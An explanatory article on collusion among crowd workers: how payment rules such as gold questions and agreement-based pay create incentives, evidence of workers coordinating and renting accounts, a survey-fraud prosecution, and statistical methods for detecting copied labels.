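# Collusion among crowd workers and payment rules designed to resist it

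## How is crowd work paid, and what counts as collusion?

Crowd work is online piecework. A requester, the person or organisation that needs the answers, splits a big job into thousands of small tasks, such as tagging a photo or judging whether a product review is favourable. A platform, or online marketplace, shows the tasks to workers and passes on the requester's payment. The workers are strangers to the requester and usually to one another, and a task often pays only a few cents.

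The best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and supplied much of the data in research on crowd work. Amazon closed it permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its closure *FAQs* (2026). Crowd work continues elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the newer companies, many of which focus on training and evaluating AI models. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, which the magazine In These Times published in 2026, Krista Pawloski also names Outlier, Appen and Telus. Pawloski started on Mechanical Turk in 2008 and later helped lead the workers' group Turkopticon. Mechanical Turk is still the best example of how pay works because Amazon published its rules in detail.

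On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a worker accepted a task and submitted an answer. The requester then had 30 days to approve it, which released the pay, or reject it. Under Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, requesters could reject work if they believed the answer was wrong or the worker had not followed the instructions. Amazon took no part in the decision. Requesters could also choose to add a bonus for good work. They therefore had nearly all the power over pay, and workers complained about it. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists mass rejections of finished work among the problems that Turkopticon's organisers had to deal with.

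Requesters pay for answers they don't already have, so they usually can't tell whether a given answer is right. To deal with this, they usually pay several workers to answer the same item and keep the most frequent answer. *Social Turing Tests*, a 2012 paper on using crowd workers to spot fake social-network accounts, describes majority voting as the most common way to get accurate results from unreliable workers.

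Take a job small enough to do the sums on. A requester has 1,000 product reviews, half of them favourable, and wants each one labelled positive or negative. Five workers label each review at 5 cents an answer, so the job costs $250 before the platform's commission. Reading a review with care costs a worker effort worth 3 cents. A worker who reads is right 70% of the time, and a worker who guesses is right half the time. If the five readers make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

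0.7⁵ + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 10(0.7³)(0.3²) ≈ 0.837.

That is about 837 correct labels, compared with 700 from a single reader. The extra 137 depend on the readers working independently, because five copies of one reader's answer are right only as often as that reader. Song, Liu and Zhang (2021) point out in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* that most methods for combining labels assume independent workers and are vulnerable when workers collude.

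### Three ways to decide who gets the money

The simplest rule is flat pay, which gives workers 5 cents for every answer they submit. A worker who reads before answering nets 2 cents after subtracting 3 cents for the effort, while a worker who guesses nets all 5. Workers have no reason to read except conscience or fear that their answer will be rejected.

The requester can instead mix in gold questions, whose correct answers the requester already knows, and make pay depend on those. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) notes that labelling systems often use gold questions to screen workers and to trigger bonuses or penalties. Mechanical Turk could mark the answers automatically. According to Amazon's *Assignment Review Policies*, the requester supplied an answer key and set the scores at which the system would approve or reject the work. In an example from Amazon's *Review Policy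 Use Cases*, a worker screens 20 photos, 5 of them gold, and has to get at least 4 of the 5 right.

Suppose that test decided pay in the review job. A batch of 20 reviews is worth $1 and takes 60 cents of effort. A reader who is right 70% of the time passes with probability 0.53 and so loses about 7 cents on average. A guesser passes with probability 0.19 and gains 19 cents, so the test drives out the people who read. (Amazon's example assumed workers with its "Masters" qualification, who were presumably right more than 70% of the time.) A longer test, with 20 gold questions in a batch of 100 reviews and a pass mark of 13, makes reading pay better than guessing. The reader now passes 77% of the time and gains 86 cents on average, while the guesser passes 13% of the time and gains 66 cents. But nearly one in four honest readers still earns nothing for $3 worth of effort, and the requester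 already knows the answers to a fifth of the questions.

Gold questions require someone to establish the correct answers beforehand. Paying for agreement avoids this by rewarding workers for giving the same answer as others. Amazon's *HIT Review Policies* gives an example in which three workers answer four questions about an item of clothing. Two of the three called it a coat, two called it blue and all three called it large, so those became the agreed answers. The fourth question was excluded because the answers, "Furry", "fur" and "furr", didn't match. One worker matched every agreed answer and scored 100%, while the other two each missed one and scored 66%. The requester could have Mechanical Turk approve or reject work automatically based on that score. If the threshold were 70%, two of the three workers would lose their pay over one dissenting answer each, even though nobody had checked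 whether the agreed answers were correct. Requesters could also combine the methods. In another of Amazon's use cases, the requester measures agreement on the 15 photos without known answers and ignores any worker who fails the gold ones.

Suppose an answer in the review job earns 5 cents if it matches that of one other worker, drawn at random from the four who labelled the same review. Two readers match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A reader therefore expects to earn 2.9 cents, slightly less than the effort costs. A guesser matches a reader half the time and expects to earn 2.5 cents for no effort.

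In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Under flat pay, five workers who all guess are in a Nash equilibrium, because any one of them who started to read would be 3 cents worse off. If all five read, they are not in equilibrium, because any one of them could save 3 cents by stopping.

A payment rule is incentive compatible if honest work is a worker's best choice, given that the others are honest. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, put it as the requirement that honest reporting be a Nash equilibrium. They were writing about buyers who rate products, and those buyers have already had the experience they report on. A crowd worker has to make the effort first, so the gain from an honest answer must cover that as well. If a match pays *p* cents, reading beats guessing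 when

0.58*p* − 3 > 0.50*p*,

which means that *p* must exceed 37.5 cents. At 40 cents a match, a reader clears 20.2 cents and a guesser 20. The rule is now incentive compatible, and the job costs about $1,160. Most of the money goes on the chance agreement that a guesser would get anyway. Fines for mismatches would make the rule cheaper, but Jurca and Faltings rule out negative payments on the ground that most online forums cannot impose punishments.

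Even a rule that passes this test guards only against workers who change their plans alone, not against two who change them together. Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (2007), had already set a harder target, that a group should not be able to coordinate on lies without losing money. A rule that achieves this is called collusion-resistant, but the term means little unless we say which kind of group the rule resists. Collusion is hardest to resist under peer prediction, the family of payment rules that score workers' answers against each other when the truth is unknown.

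### Where collusion begins

Collusion in crowd work is coordination among workers that raises their pay or cuts their effort at the expense of independent, informative answers. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) describes the typical arrangement, in which one member of the group does the task and the rest copy, often changing a few answers slightly to make the match less obvious.

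Suppose the five workers on a review do this under the 5-cent flat rate. Together they still collect 25 cents, but they spend 3 cents of effort where honest workers would spend 15, so they net 22 cents a review instead of 10. Five people who simply guessed would net 25, so without checks workers would have no reason to organise. Organising helps when a check keeps guessers from being paid, because answers copied from someone who did the reading look like honest work.

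Much of the contact between workers is not collusion. Pawloski recalls Mechanical Turk workers using Reddit and Facebook to find one another and share tips about good and bad requesters, and Turkopticon built a database of more than half a million requester reviews. A warning that a requester rejects work unfairly changes which tasks people accept, but not how they answer them. Amazon's rule was broader. It told workers not to share a task's content or their answers with anyone but the requester, except to report abuse. That would prohibit a worker from quoting a confusing task on a forum to ask what it means. If the reply helps people understand the task correctly, their answers become more alike but also more accurate, which is hard to call collusion. A post that says "just answer positive, it always goes through" can more reasonably be called collusion, even if its readers never communicate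 with each other.

Careless workers acting alone also differ from colluders in the errors they make. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulates two kinds of harmful worker. "Spam" workers each pick every label at random, while colluding workers all give the same random label. Independent guesses partly cancel out in a vote, but identical ones all count toward a single label. The simulated colluders were trying to steer the vote, which someone who only wanted to be paid without doing the work would not bother to do.

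In sabotage, a group colludes to get a particular result, such as a better rating for its own product. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues call copying to avoid work "non-adversarial" to distinguish it from sabotage. They expect a saboteur to rate most products close to the average, as camouflage, and give extreme ratings to the few that matter, while a copier follows the group's leader on every product. The two motives also call for different remedies. Someone who copies to save 3 cents of effort will stop once copying costs more than 3 cents. Because a saboteur stands to gain something outside the task, Jurca and Faltings let the designer choose how much more honest reporting must pay than lying, so as to offset that gain. A margin of a few cents won't offset the gain from a product launch.

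### What sort of group it is

The proportion of workers who collude matters more than almost any other factor. If only some collude, the others still answer honestly, and a payment rule can use their answers for comparison even when the requester doesn't know which ones are honest. If everyone who answers a review colludes, comparing their answers adds no outside information, and a requester who wants to know the truth needs gold questions or an expert. Cases in between are awkward because colluders can decide every majority vote while some honest answers remain, as when three of five workers collude.

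Collusion plans also differ in whether everyone does the same thing. All members may follow one script, such as "always answer positive", and Jurca and Faltings observe that a public blog post is enough to coordinate that. No colluder has to know who the others are. A plan with different roles, in which one person reads and four copy, or four answer positive and one answers negative, requires members to know who is doing what, and it leaves a trace they may not want. A requester can spoil the common script by paying little or nothing for unanimous answers, but a group that can assign roles will have one member answer differently.

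Colluders can use side payments, which are transfers from one member to another, to compensate a member who would otherwise go unpaid for dissenting. In the copying scheme above, the reader clears 2 cents a review and each copier clears 5, so the reader has reason to object. If each copier gives the reader 0.6 cents, all five end up with 4.4. A payment rule can defeat a group that lacks such transfers by making sure that some member always does worse than under honest work, but when members can pay one another, only the group's total matters. If all the workers collude and can also pay one another, no payment rule that relies on their answers can work, because the group will choose whichever answers bring in the most money, regardless of the truth. Jurca and Faltings regard this case as hopeless from the start. They also think it uncommon among separate people, since moving fractions of a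 cent between strangers is more trouble than it is worth. That seems right for a crowd of anonymous accounts, but much less so for friends in one room, who can settle up in cash at the end of the week.

Workers who agree on a plan before they see the task can only fix a general policy, but workers who confer afterwards can compare what each of them read. This defeats any rule that pays solely by comparing workers' answers. Under such a rule, the payment depends on a worker's own answer and on how many of the others answered "positive". Once the worker knows that number, each answer is worth a fixed sum, and the worker will choose the one that pays more whether the review was good or bad. An incentive-compatible rule would have to make "positive" worth more after a good review and "negative" worth more after a bad one, with the same answers from everyone else, and it can't do both. The argument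 doesn't apply to gold questions as long as the group can't tell which questions they are.

Finally, an apparent group of workers may be one person controlling several accounts, known as sybils. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey, distinguishes sybil fraud from collusion by whether one person benefits or several. The behaviour can look much the same, but sybils are harder to design payment rules against. Their owner sees every task before answering, assigns roles at will and needs no side payments because all the money goes to one person. Rewarding workers for informing on each other doesn't help either, because the same person controls all the accounts.

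Other defences don't depend on how many people are involved. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues look for suspiciously similar answers, whether five accounts belong to five people or to one. Identity checks target sybils directly, but they can also penalise innocent workers. Kauffman recalls security measures on Mechanical Turk that could ban workers for sharing an internet address, including family members working from the same house.

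## How do workers coordinate, and how often?

Most platforms give crowd workers no way to talk to each other, and a requester sees little more than a list of account numbers. But in two studies in the mid-2010s, Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri of Microsoft Research, working with different colleagues on each, found that many workers were in touch. Neither study set out to count cheats, so their figures measure contact and are only indirect evidence about collusion.

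### Forums and missed calls

Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, studied four platforms between 2013 and 2015. Mechanical Turk and UHRS, Microsoft's in-house equivalent, were online marketplaces for small tasks, while LeadGenius and Amara put their workers into teams. The researchers interviewed 118 workers in India face to face and collected 1,364 surveys from workers in India and the United States. They also posted a task on Mechanical Turk that paid 25 cents for putting a pin on a map, and asked everyone who did it how they had found it. Of 4,856 responses, 41.3% came through an online forum and 36.0% from searching the site. On days with more than 100 workers, the forums' share rose to 55.4%. People tend to tell their friends about a task that pays 25 cents for less than a minute's work, so the forums' share is probably lower for ordinary tasks.

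Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, tried to map which Mechanical Turk workers were in touch with each other. For $1, each worker picked a nickname, swapped nicknames with any other workers they knew, and used those to add links to a shared map. Workers needed the other person's nickname to add a link and got no extra pay for it, so they had little reason to invent links. In August and September 2015, 10,354 people did the task, which the researchers thought was close to a census of active workers. Only 1,389 of them (13.4%) had at least one link. The median worker in that group had two links, though one had 321.

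The true share of workers in contact was probably higher, because some who knew each other wouldn't have bothered to swap nicknames. Of all the workers, 59.1% said they regularly used at least one forum, where even people with no links could coordinate through a public post.

Most of the talk was about finding work. Among linked pairs in the United States, 83.2% talked about tasks and 12.5% about daily life. Elsewhere, the figures were 61.2% and 30.2%. Gray and colleagues interviewed a worker in Hyderabad, whom they call Fareed, who had about 150 Facebook friends who told each other about good jobs. The closer ones would ring him and hang up before the call connected, a free signal to get to his computer. Others shared keyboard shortcuts or warned each other about requesters who rejected work.

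It is harder to say how much of the talk was about answers. Yin and colleagues sorted it into tasks, requesters, scripts and tools, daily life, and "other". These categories don't separate copying answers from passing on a link to a well-paid survey, since workers would have had to report both under "tasks" or "other". The researchers mention that workers might share answers, but they didn't measure it. Gray and colleagues came a little closer by asking workers what they typically did when they couldn't understand a task's instructions. About 5% asked on a forum or blog, and another 5% asked a friend or relative who also did crowd work. Those workers wanted to know what the question meant, which is different from asking for the answer.

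Links were rare enough that workers drawn at random would hardly ever know each other. Yin and colleagues recorded 5,268 links among some 53.6 million possible pairs. If the requester in the review job draws five workers at random for each of the 1,000 reviews, each review involves ten pairs, and the whole job would contain about one linked pair.

But workers who arrive through a forum post aren't a random draw. Among linked workers who used the most popular Reddit forum, the average worker was linked to 4.9% of those who did the task on the same day, but only 0.5% of those who did it on other days. If all five workers on each review came from that group on one day, there would be about one linked pair for every two reviews. Nearly all of those pairs may be innocent, but a requester who fills a well-paid job within hours has probably hired many people who know each other.

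### Friends and relatives

Forums are the easiest kind of contact to study because they leave a public record, but workers outside the United States relied on them much less. Yin and colleagues found that 76.7% of linked pairs there communicated one-to-one, such as by instant message or in person. In the interviews in India, Poonam and Sanjay, a married couple who both worked on UHRS, admitted "somewhat sheepishly" that they handed tasks to each other, with Poonam taking the language tasks and Sanjay the visual ones. Kali, a former engineer, had her sons help her sort search terms and adult content.

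A platform that expects each account holder to work alone would object to all of this, but these practices don't fit the definition of collusion very well. If Sanjay is better at judging images, the requester gets a better answer when he does the image task. The requester would lose out if he and his wife both received the same image and one copied the other, because it would then pay for two opinions and get one. The two situations are hard to tell apart from outside. Another interviewee, Akbar, lived within a few kilometres of friends who also worked on Mechanical Turk. They all used separate internet connections for fear that sharing one would get their accounts suspended, but one person running several accounts would have good reason to do the same.

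### Accounts for rent

Some workers use accounts that belong to other people. Joseph, a student in Kerala, couldn't open a Mechanical Turk account because his identity papers showed an old address. He bought one from an agency, but it was soon suspended. He then found a man on Facebook who no longer used his own account. Joseph worked under the man's name and paid him 20% of the earnings, and the man cashed the cheques. Joseph kept about 20,000 rupees a month, then worth $330. As far as the interview shows, he did the work honestly.

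People now also trade accounts on platforms where workers train AI models. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by two reporters who held fellowships there in 2024–25, describes a market in accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each country, so an American or European account is worth more than a Kenyan or Indian one. The reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, where a man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an account using a Spanish resident's identity. He said he prepared ten false accounts a day. Another seller took $100 for an account, demanded $50 more and never delivered it.

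The reporters also posed as a Romanian account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer with them. One said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half. Another said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Nobody has verified these claims, and people who sell accounts have reason to exaggerate. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

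Joseph's arrangement poses little risk to a requester who pays by comparing answers, because one person still reads the task and gives one answer, even if the name on the account is wrong. But a manager with 40 accounts could supply all five answers to a review, though AlgorithmWatch doesn't report anyone doing that. The man with the Canadian account said that poor work got accounts suspended, so people who depend on rented accounts may have more reason than most to be careful. The danger is that a platform can no longer use identity checks to know how many separate people are behind the answers.

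### A fraud organised by managers

In the largest recent case, executives ran a scheme to fake answers to paid surveys. Op4G and Slice were American market research firms that kept panels of people willing to take surveys and sold their answers to clients. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (2026), several of those involved decided in 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating data. They recruited people they called "ants", who posed as genuine survey takers for a small fee. The organisers told the ants how to answer the screening questions, how long to spend on a survey and how to hide their location.

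Between 2014 and early 2025, the two firms billed over $10 million for work that included false answers. In the later years, false data helped bring in about 90% of their revenue. The local radio station WZID reported at least 64 alleged victims, including Google and Seattle Children's Hospital, in its coverage of another executive's guilty plea.

The firms often mixed real answers with false ones, a practice they called "scrambling the eggs", according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026). David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had hired Op4G in 2020 for a survey about mindfulness. After the indictment, an FBI agent told him that some of the firm's data were real, but that nobody could say how much of his was fake. Victorson threw out all his data and collected it again. The main findings held, with slightly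 different numbers. Another team asked a journal to retract its 2023 study of young adults with cancer, although the researchers couldn't establish that any of their data were false.

A better payment rule for survey takers would not have helped these clients, because they paid the firm, and the firm chose who answered and how much to pay them. Rules that reward workers for honest answers depend on the platform's operator wanting honest answers too. A whistleblower inside Op4G, who had joined as chief operating officer in 2022, exposed the scheme.

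### Why workers help each other

Most cooperation among crowd workers is a reasonable response to the terms of the job and is unrelated to fraud. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for work, unclear evaluation and loss of access to work among the problems facing US data workers. Futurism cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the past year.

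Rejections make it riskier to work alone. A worker on Mechanical Turk whose answer was rejected lost the pay and also got a lower approval rate, the share of submitted tasks that requesters had accepted. Gray and colleagues report that workers with a rate even in the low 90s couldn't take most tasks. Suppose a newcomer has had 100 answers approved and then misreads the instructions for a batch of ten. If the requester rejects the batch, the approval rate drops from 100% to about 91%. At 5 cents an answer, the lost pay is only 50 cents, but the worker may lose access to most of the better jobs. Fareed said he had more rejections when he started because he didn't know the requesters or understand the instructions. He learned to ask a friend, since requesters were slow to reply.

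Workers also coordinate to get better terms. In Kenya, underpaid labellers are organising through the Data Labelers Association, as Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. This may well raise their pay, but it isn't collusion in the sense used here, because it doesn't make anyone's answers less honest or less independent.

A rule against all contact would therefore stop many conversations that requesters have no reason to mind. It would also cut workers off from basic news about their jobs. When Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would close, only a fraction of workers saw the notice on the site, and Kauffman writes that most of the workers she encountered heard about it from one another.

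The case for some restriction is that workers can share answers as easily as help through the same channels. They can also pool what they know to recognise gold questions, which weakens one of the few checks that don't depend on other workers' answers. Honest workers have their own reasons to want cheating stopped, because when pay depends on agreeing with the majority, three people copying the same wrong answer can cost two careful workers their money.

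Gray and colleagues suggest separating tasks into two streams. Workers could openly discuss tasks such as checking a business's address, where a second opinion does no harm. For surveys and for labels used to train AI, requesters would ask for independent answers and explain why they needed them. This seems better than a general ban, although it relies on workers accepting the explanation. LeadGenius went further by giving workers a chat tool and paying team leaders to answer questions, so confused workers could get help without going to a forum.

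Stricter surveillance also burdens honest workers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe in October 2026 over the data Outlier collects on its workers, challenging its tracking and biometric checks. Scale AI rejects the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have made no finding.

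### Why there is no good figure for prevalence

None of these studies or cases gives a reliable overall rate of collusion in crowd work. The 13.4% of workers with a link to someone else were mostly telling each other about good jobs, and that figure leaves out anyone who copied from a public post or ran several accounts alone. Reporters and prosecutors describe the schemes they have found but don't count honest workers for comparison.

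Asking workers directly is unlikely to settle the question, since people who hide something from a platform have little reason to tell a researcher. Gray's team learned about Poonam and Sanjay's arrangement through fieldwork, spending an average of 40 hours a week with a core group of 40 workers. Few studies of online labour include such intensive fieldwork.

Answers alone are an uncertain guide to collusion, because two workers who copy a correct answer look just like two who worked it out. Statistical tests for copying also depend on assumptions about how honest workers behave. Counts of suspended accounts are unreliable too, because they would include families who shared a connection and omit every group that escaped notice. Opinion pollsters have a similar difficulty with bogus answers in online surveys that anyone can join. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer,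 2026) found that removing suspected cases generally improved the data but that no single method reliably solved the problem.

Platforms are in the best position to investigate because they hold the payment and login records that might connect accounts, but they don't always share what they know. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who had signed up were the ones doing the work, the company replied with a general statement about its safeguards.

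Some shortcuts can be observed directly. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Guntuku (2026) matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories with a research platform's records of 712,930 submissions. 68% of the workers had used AI on a study, but only 1% of submissions involved it. A similar study of collusion would need workers to donate their private group chats. The worst offenders would be the least likely to volunteer, and each donor would expose other people who hadn't agreed to take part.

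Even an accurate collusion rate is not enough to work out how many labels colluders control, because that also depends on how their answers are distributed. Suppose colluders supply 1% of the answers in the review job, or 50 out of 5,000. If those answers fall at random across the reviews, three or more will land on the same review only about once in 100,000 reviews, so the colluders will almost never control a majority vote. But if the 50 answers come from a group of five who all work on the same ten reviews, the group decides the label on all ten.

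## What does collusion do to labels and costs, and can the answers reveal it?

In the review job, the majority of five independent readers is right on 83.7% of reviews. Suppose one of the five copies another. Their shared answer now carries two votes, while the other three workers still read for themselves. If the shared answer is right, the majority is right unless all three of the others are wrong. If it is wrong, all three of the others must be right to overturn it. The majority is therefore right with probability

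0.7(1 − 0.3³) + 0.3(0.7³) = 0.784.

The requester pays for five answers but gets exactly the accuracy of three independent readers. If a third worker joins the copying, the group always outvotes the other two, and accuracy falls to the 70% of a single reader. The job still costs $250, but one worker could have supplied equally accurate labels for $50.

| Workers sharing one answer | Correct labels | Unanimous reviews | Spent on copies |
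|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 17% | $0 |
| Two | 78.4% | 25% | $50 |
| Three | 70% | 37% | $100 |
| Four | 70% | 58% | $150 |
| All five | 70% | 100% | $200 |

A requester who takes agreement as a sign of quality will be misled, because unanimous reviews become more common as the labels get worse.

The table assumes that someone in the group reads the review. If the three workers share a random guess instead, the majority label is right only half the time. If they guessed separately and the other two workers still read the review, it would be right 65% of the time.

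### How copiers come to look like experts

A plain majority vote counts every worker equally. Many requesters prefer to give better workers more weight, so they have to work out who those workers are without knowing the right answers. A standard method is the Dawid–Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It assumes that workers answer independently and gives each one a set of error rates, such as how often that worker calls a negative review positive. The simplest version gives each worker a single accuracy rate.

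A procedure called expectation-maximisation fits the model by going back and forth between the labels and the workers. It can start from the majority labels and score each worker by how often they agree with them. It then takes a new vote in which higher-scoring workers count for more, scores everyone again, and repeats until the numbers settle. (The full version works with the probability of each label instead of treating it as certain.)

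Copying inflates the copiers' estimated accuracy in the first round of scoring. If only two of the five workers share their answers, and all five are right 70% of the time, each copier agrees with the majority on 88% of reviews and each of the others on only 70%. A worker with estimated accuracy *a* gets a voting weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which is 1.98 for each copier and 0.86 for each honest reader. The pair's combined weight of 3.95 exceeds the other three's 2.57, so after one round of reweighting the pair wins even when all three honest readers disagree with it, and the accuracy of the labels falls from 78.4% to 70%.

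Song and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten workers, three of whom colluded. Even when the colluders were as accurate as everyone else, the version of Dawid–Skene that estimates a separate accuracy for each worker did worse than a plain majority vote, because it overestimated the colluders' accuracy.

Collusion also hurts honest workers' standing. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, give an example with two honest workers and three fake accounts that one person controls. One honest worker answers six questions correctly but gets credit for only two, because the fake accounts outvote the other four answers. One of the fake accounts gets credit for all six of its answers, though most are wrong.

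These scores can decide who keeps working. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a labelling project that used the Dawid–Skene model to remove several low performers from its pool. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, classed Mechanical Turk workers as malicious if they agreed with the majority of the other seven workers less than 25% of the time. Both rules are reasonable against people who guess alone, but a group whose members copy from one another and form the majority would pass easily. Anyone who failed would probably be outside the group.

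### Looking for people who are too alike

A detector therefore has to compare workers with each other as well as with the consensus. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues did this for product ratings, using a very rare kind of dataset that included real answers from people who had admitted colluding. An e-commerce company supplied ratings of 20 products, on a scale of 1 to 10, by 123 people, 36 of whom had confessed to working in about six groups of two to eleven members.

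The method first subtracts each product's average rating from everyone's rating of it, so that two people don't look suspicious just for liking a popular product. It then compares each pair of raters' adjusted ratings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two people depart from the average in exactly the same pattern and around 0 when their departures are unrelated. It treats any pair above 0.85 as colluding. Slightly changing the copied ratings does little to hide the copying, since a copier who turns a 9 into an 8 still follows the leader's pattern.

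The method found 94.7% of the colluders, and 85.7% of the people it flagged were colluders. Those percentages fit 42 people flagged, six of whom had not confessed, though some of the six may have colluded without admitting it. The percentages also imply 38 colluders instead of the published 36, so one of the published figures is slightly off.

To correct the ratings, the researchers counted each suspected group as one person who gave the group's average rating. Products have no true rating, so they measured error against averages that counted each group that had admitted colluding as one person. The correction reduced the median error from 5.33% to 0.70% and the largest from 17.94% to 2.85%. The colluders had distorted the ratings even though they had no interest in which products did well.

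This is the best evidence that detection can work on real colluders, but it comes from one small data set of opinions in which nearly a third of the people colluded. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warn that the method may do worse on questions with right answers, because it could flag people for answering correctly. For example, two readers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of reviews even if they don't collude.

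### Why shared mistakes are better evidence

There are usually more ways to be wrong than right, so two people who make the same mistake are more suspicious than two who give the same correct answer. Jiang, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers*, turn this into a formula. Suppose two workers have accuracies *A*₁ and *A*₂, and a question has *m* equally tempting wrong answers. If they work independently, the chances of a match are

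both right: *A*₁*A*₂
same mistake: (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)/*m*.

If the first worker copies the second with probability *r* on each question, and otherwise works alone, the chances become

both right: *rA*₂ + (1 − *r*)*A*₁*A*₂
same mistake: *r*(1 − *A*₂) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)/*m*.

Dividing the second set by the first shows how much each outcome should change the odds of copying. Suppose both workers are right 70% of the time, each question has four possible wrong answers, and *r* is 0.4, the value Jiang and colleagues chose for their main tests. A shared correct answer then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, a shared mistake by 5.9, and a disagreement by 0.6. If the odds start at 1 to 4, three shared mistakes alone raise them to about 52 to 1.

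Collusion is harder to detect in the review job because there is only one wrong answer, so everyone who misreads a review gives the same one. Each shared mistake multiplies the odds of collusion by 1.9, so three would raise them from 1:4 to only about 1.8:1.

Popular misconceptions weaken the evidence too. Jiang and colleagues give the example of people who think Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they adjust the formula for mistakes that are more common than others. If 80% of those who get the question wrong say Sydney, and the rest split evenly among three other cities, a shared mistake multiplies the odds by 2.6 instead of 5.9.

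The method also requires identifying which answers are mistakes. It starts with the majority vote, estimates who copied whom, gives less weight to answers that were probably copied, and then recalculates the vote. If the copiers controlled most of the early votes, the method would at first treat their shared mistakes as correct and the honest workers' answers as errors.

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on 300 questions from a Qatari web forum, with 120 workers labelling comments as good, bad or other. They turned 30 of the workers into copiers by replacing their answers with other workers' answers. The method was 8.4% more accurate than a majority vote on average, and 7.4% more accurate than a version that assumed nobody copied. Because the researchers created the copiers, these results show how well the method corrects the kind of copying it was built to find.

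### Estimating how often two people collude

Real colluders may copy only when a task is tedious, or copy from different people on different days. Sorting everyone into fixed groups would miss this, so Song and colleagues instead give each pair of workers a probability, *H*, of colluding on any given task. Workers who collude always give the same answer. Otherwise they agree only by chance, with a probability *q* that depends on their error rates. They therefore agree with probability

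*H* + (1 − *H*)*q*.

Two independent readers in the review job agree 58% of the time. If a pair agrees on 79 of 100 reviews, the best estimate of *H* is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5, which means they colluded on about half of the reviews.

On its own, this would cast suspicion on any pair that happened to agree a little more than expected. Song and colleagues therefore add a penalty for every pair that the model treats as colluding. The penalty, known as the adaptive LASSO, is heavier for pairs whose first estimate of *H* was small, and it pushes weak estimates to zero. They prove that the method will almost certainly pick out exactly the right pairs if it has enough tasks and its assumptions hold. The method then gives less weight to matching answers from pairs that probably colluded.

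The new method worked well in many of the simulations. When five of ten workers always shared a random guess, a majority vote was right about half the time, while the new method was right more than 80% of the time given enough tasks. Its weak point is *q*, because judging whether two people agree too often requires an assumption about how honest workers behave.

That weakness shows up in four sets of real labels, where the researchers knew the right answers but not whether anyone had colluded. They tried several models of honest work, from the simplest, in which all workers are equally accurate, to the most flexible, in which each worker's accuracy can vary by category.

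| Task | Pairs of workers | Pairs flagged, simplest model | Accuracy before and after | Pairs flagged, most flexible model | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two blue birds apart | 741 | 446 | 74.1%, 75.9% | 0 | 88.0%, 88.0% |
| Spotting ducks | 1,310 | 967 | 68.3%, 73.8% | 301 | 60.0%, 60.4% |
| Judging the mood of tweets | 1,005 | 494 | 69.2%, 68.9% | 445 | 71.2%, 71.8% |
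| Matching documents to topics | 688 | 326 | 83.0%, 83.0% | 198 | 72.3%, 64.5% |

For the blue birds, one model found 446 colluding pairs of workers and another found none, using the same answers. The second model was also much more accurate, so the 446 pairs probably just tended to confuse the birds in the same way. On the duck photos, a third model flagged 1,300 of the 1,310 pairs, but collusion on that scale is very unlikely. The photos also included geese and grebes, which workers could mistake for ducks without colluding.

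Even so, giving less weight to shared errors can improve labels when nobody has colluded. When Song and colleagues gave the flexible model the true proportion of duck photos, the correction raised its accuracy from 61.3% to 91.3%. It still flagged 878 pairs of workers. Those flags may have helped identify the duck photos, but they would be a bad reason to suspend anyone.

Song and colleagues also ran their method on ratings from people who had admitted colluding, after converting the 10-point scale into four categories. The more flexible models clearly revealed the real groups but also produced some false detections. They show this result in a figure, without a detection rate to compare with the 94.7% from the simpler similarity test.

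### Correcting labels without settling who colluded

A requester who only wants good labels can check only whether the repeated answers are affecting the result. In *Collusion-Proof Result Inference in Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2018) take each set of identical answers, compute the final labels with all the copies and then without the duplicates, and check how much the workers' apparent performance changes.

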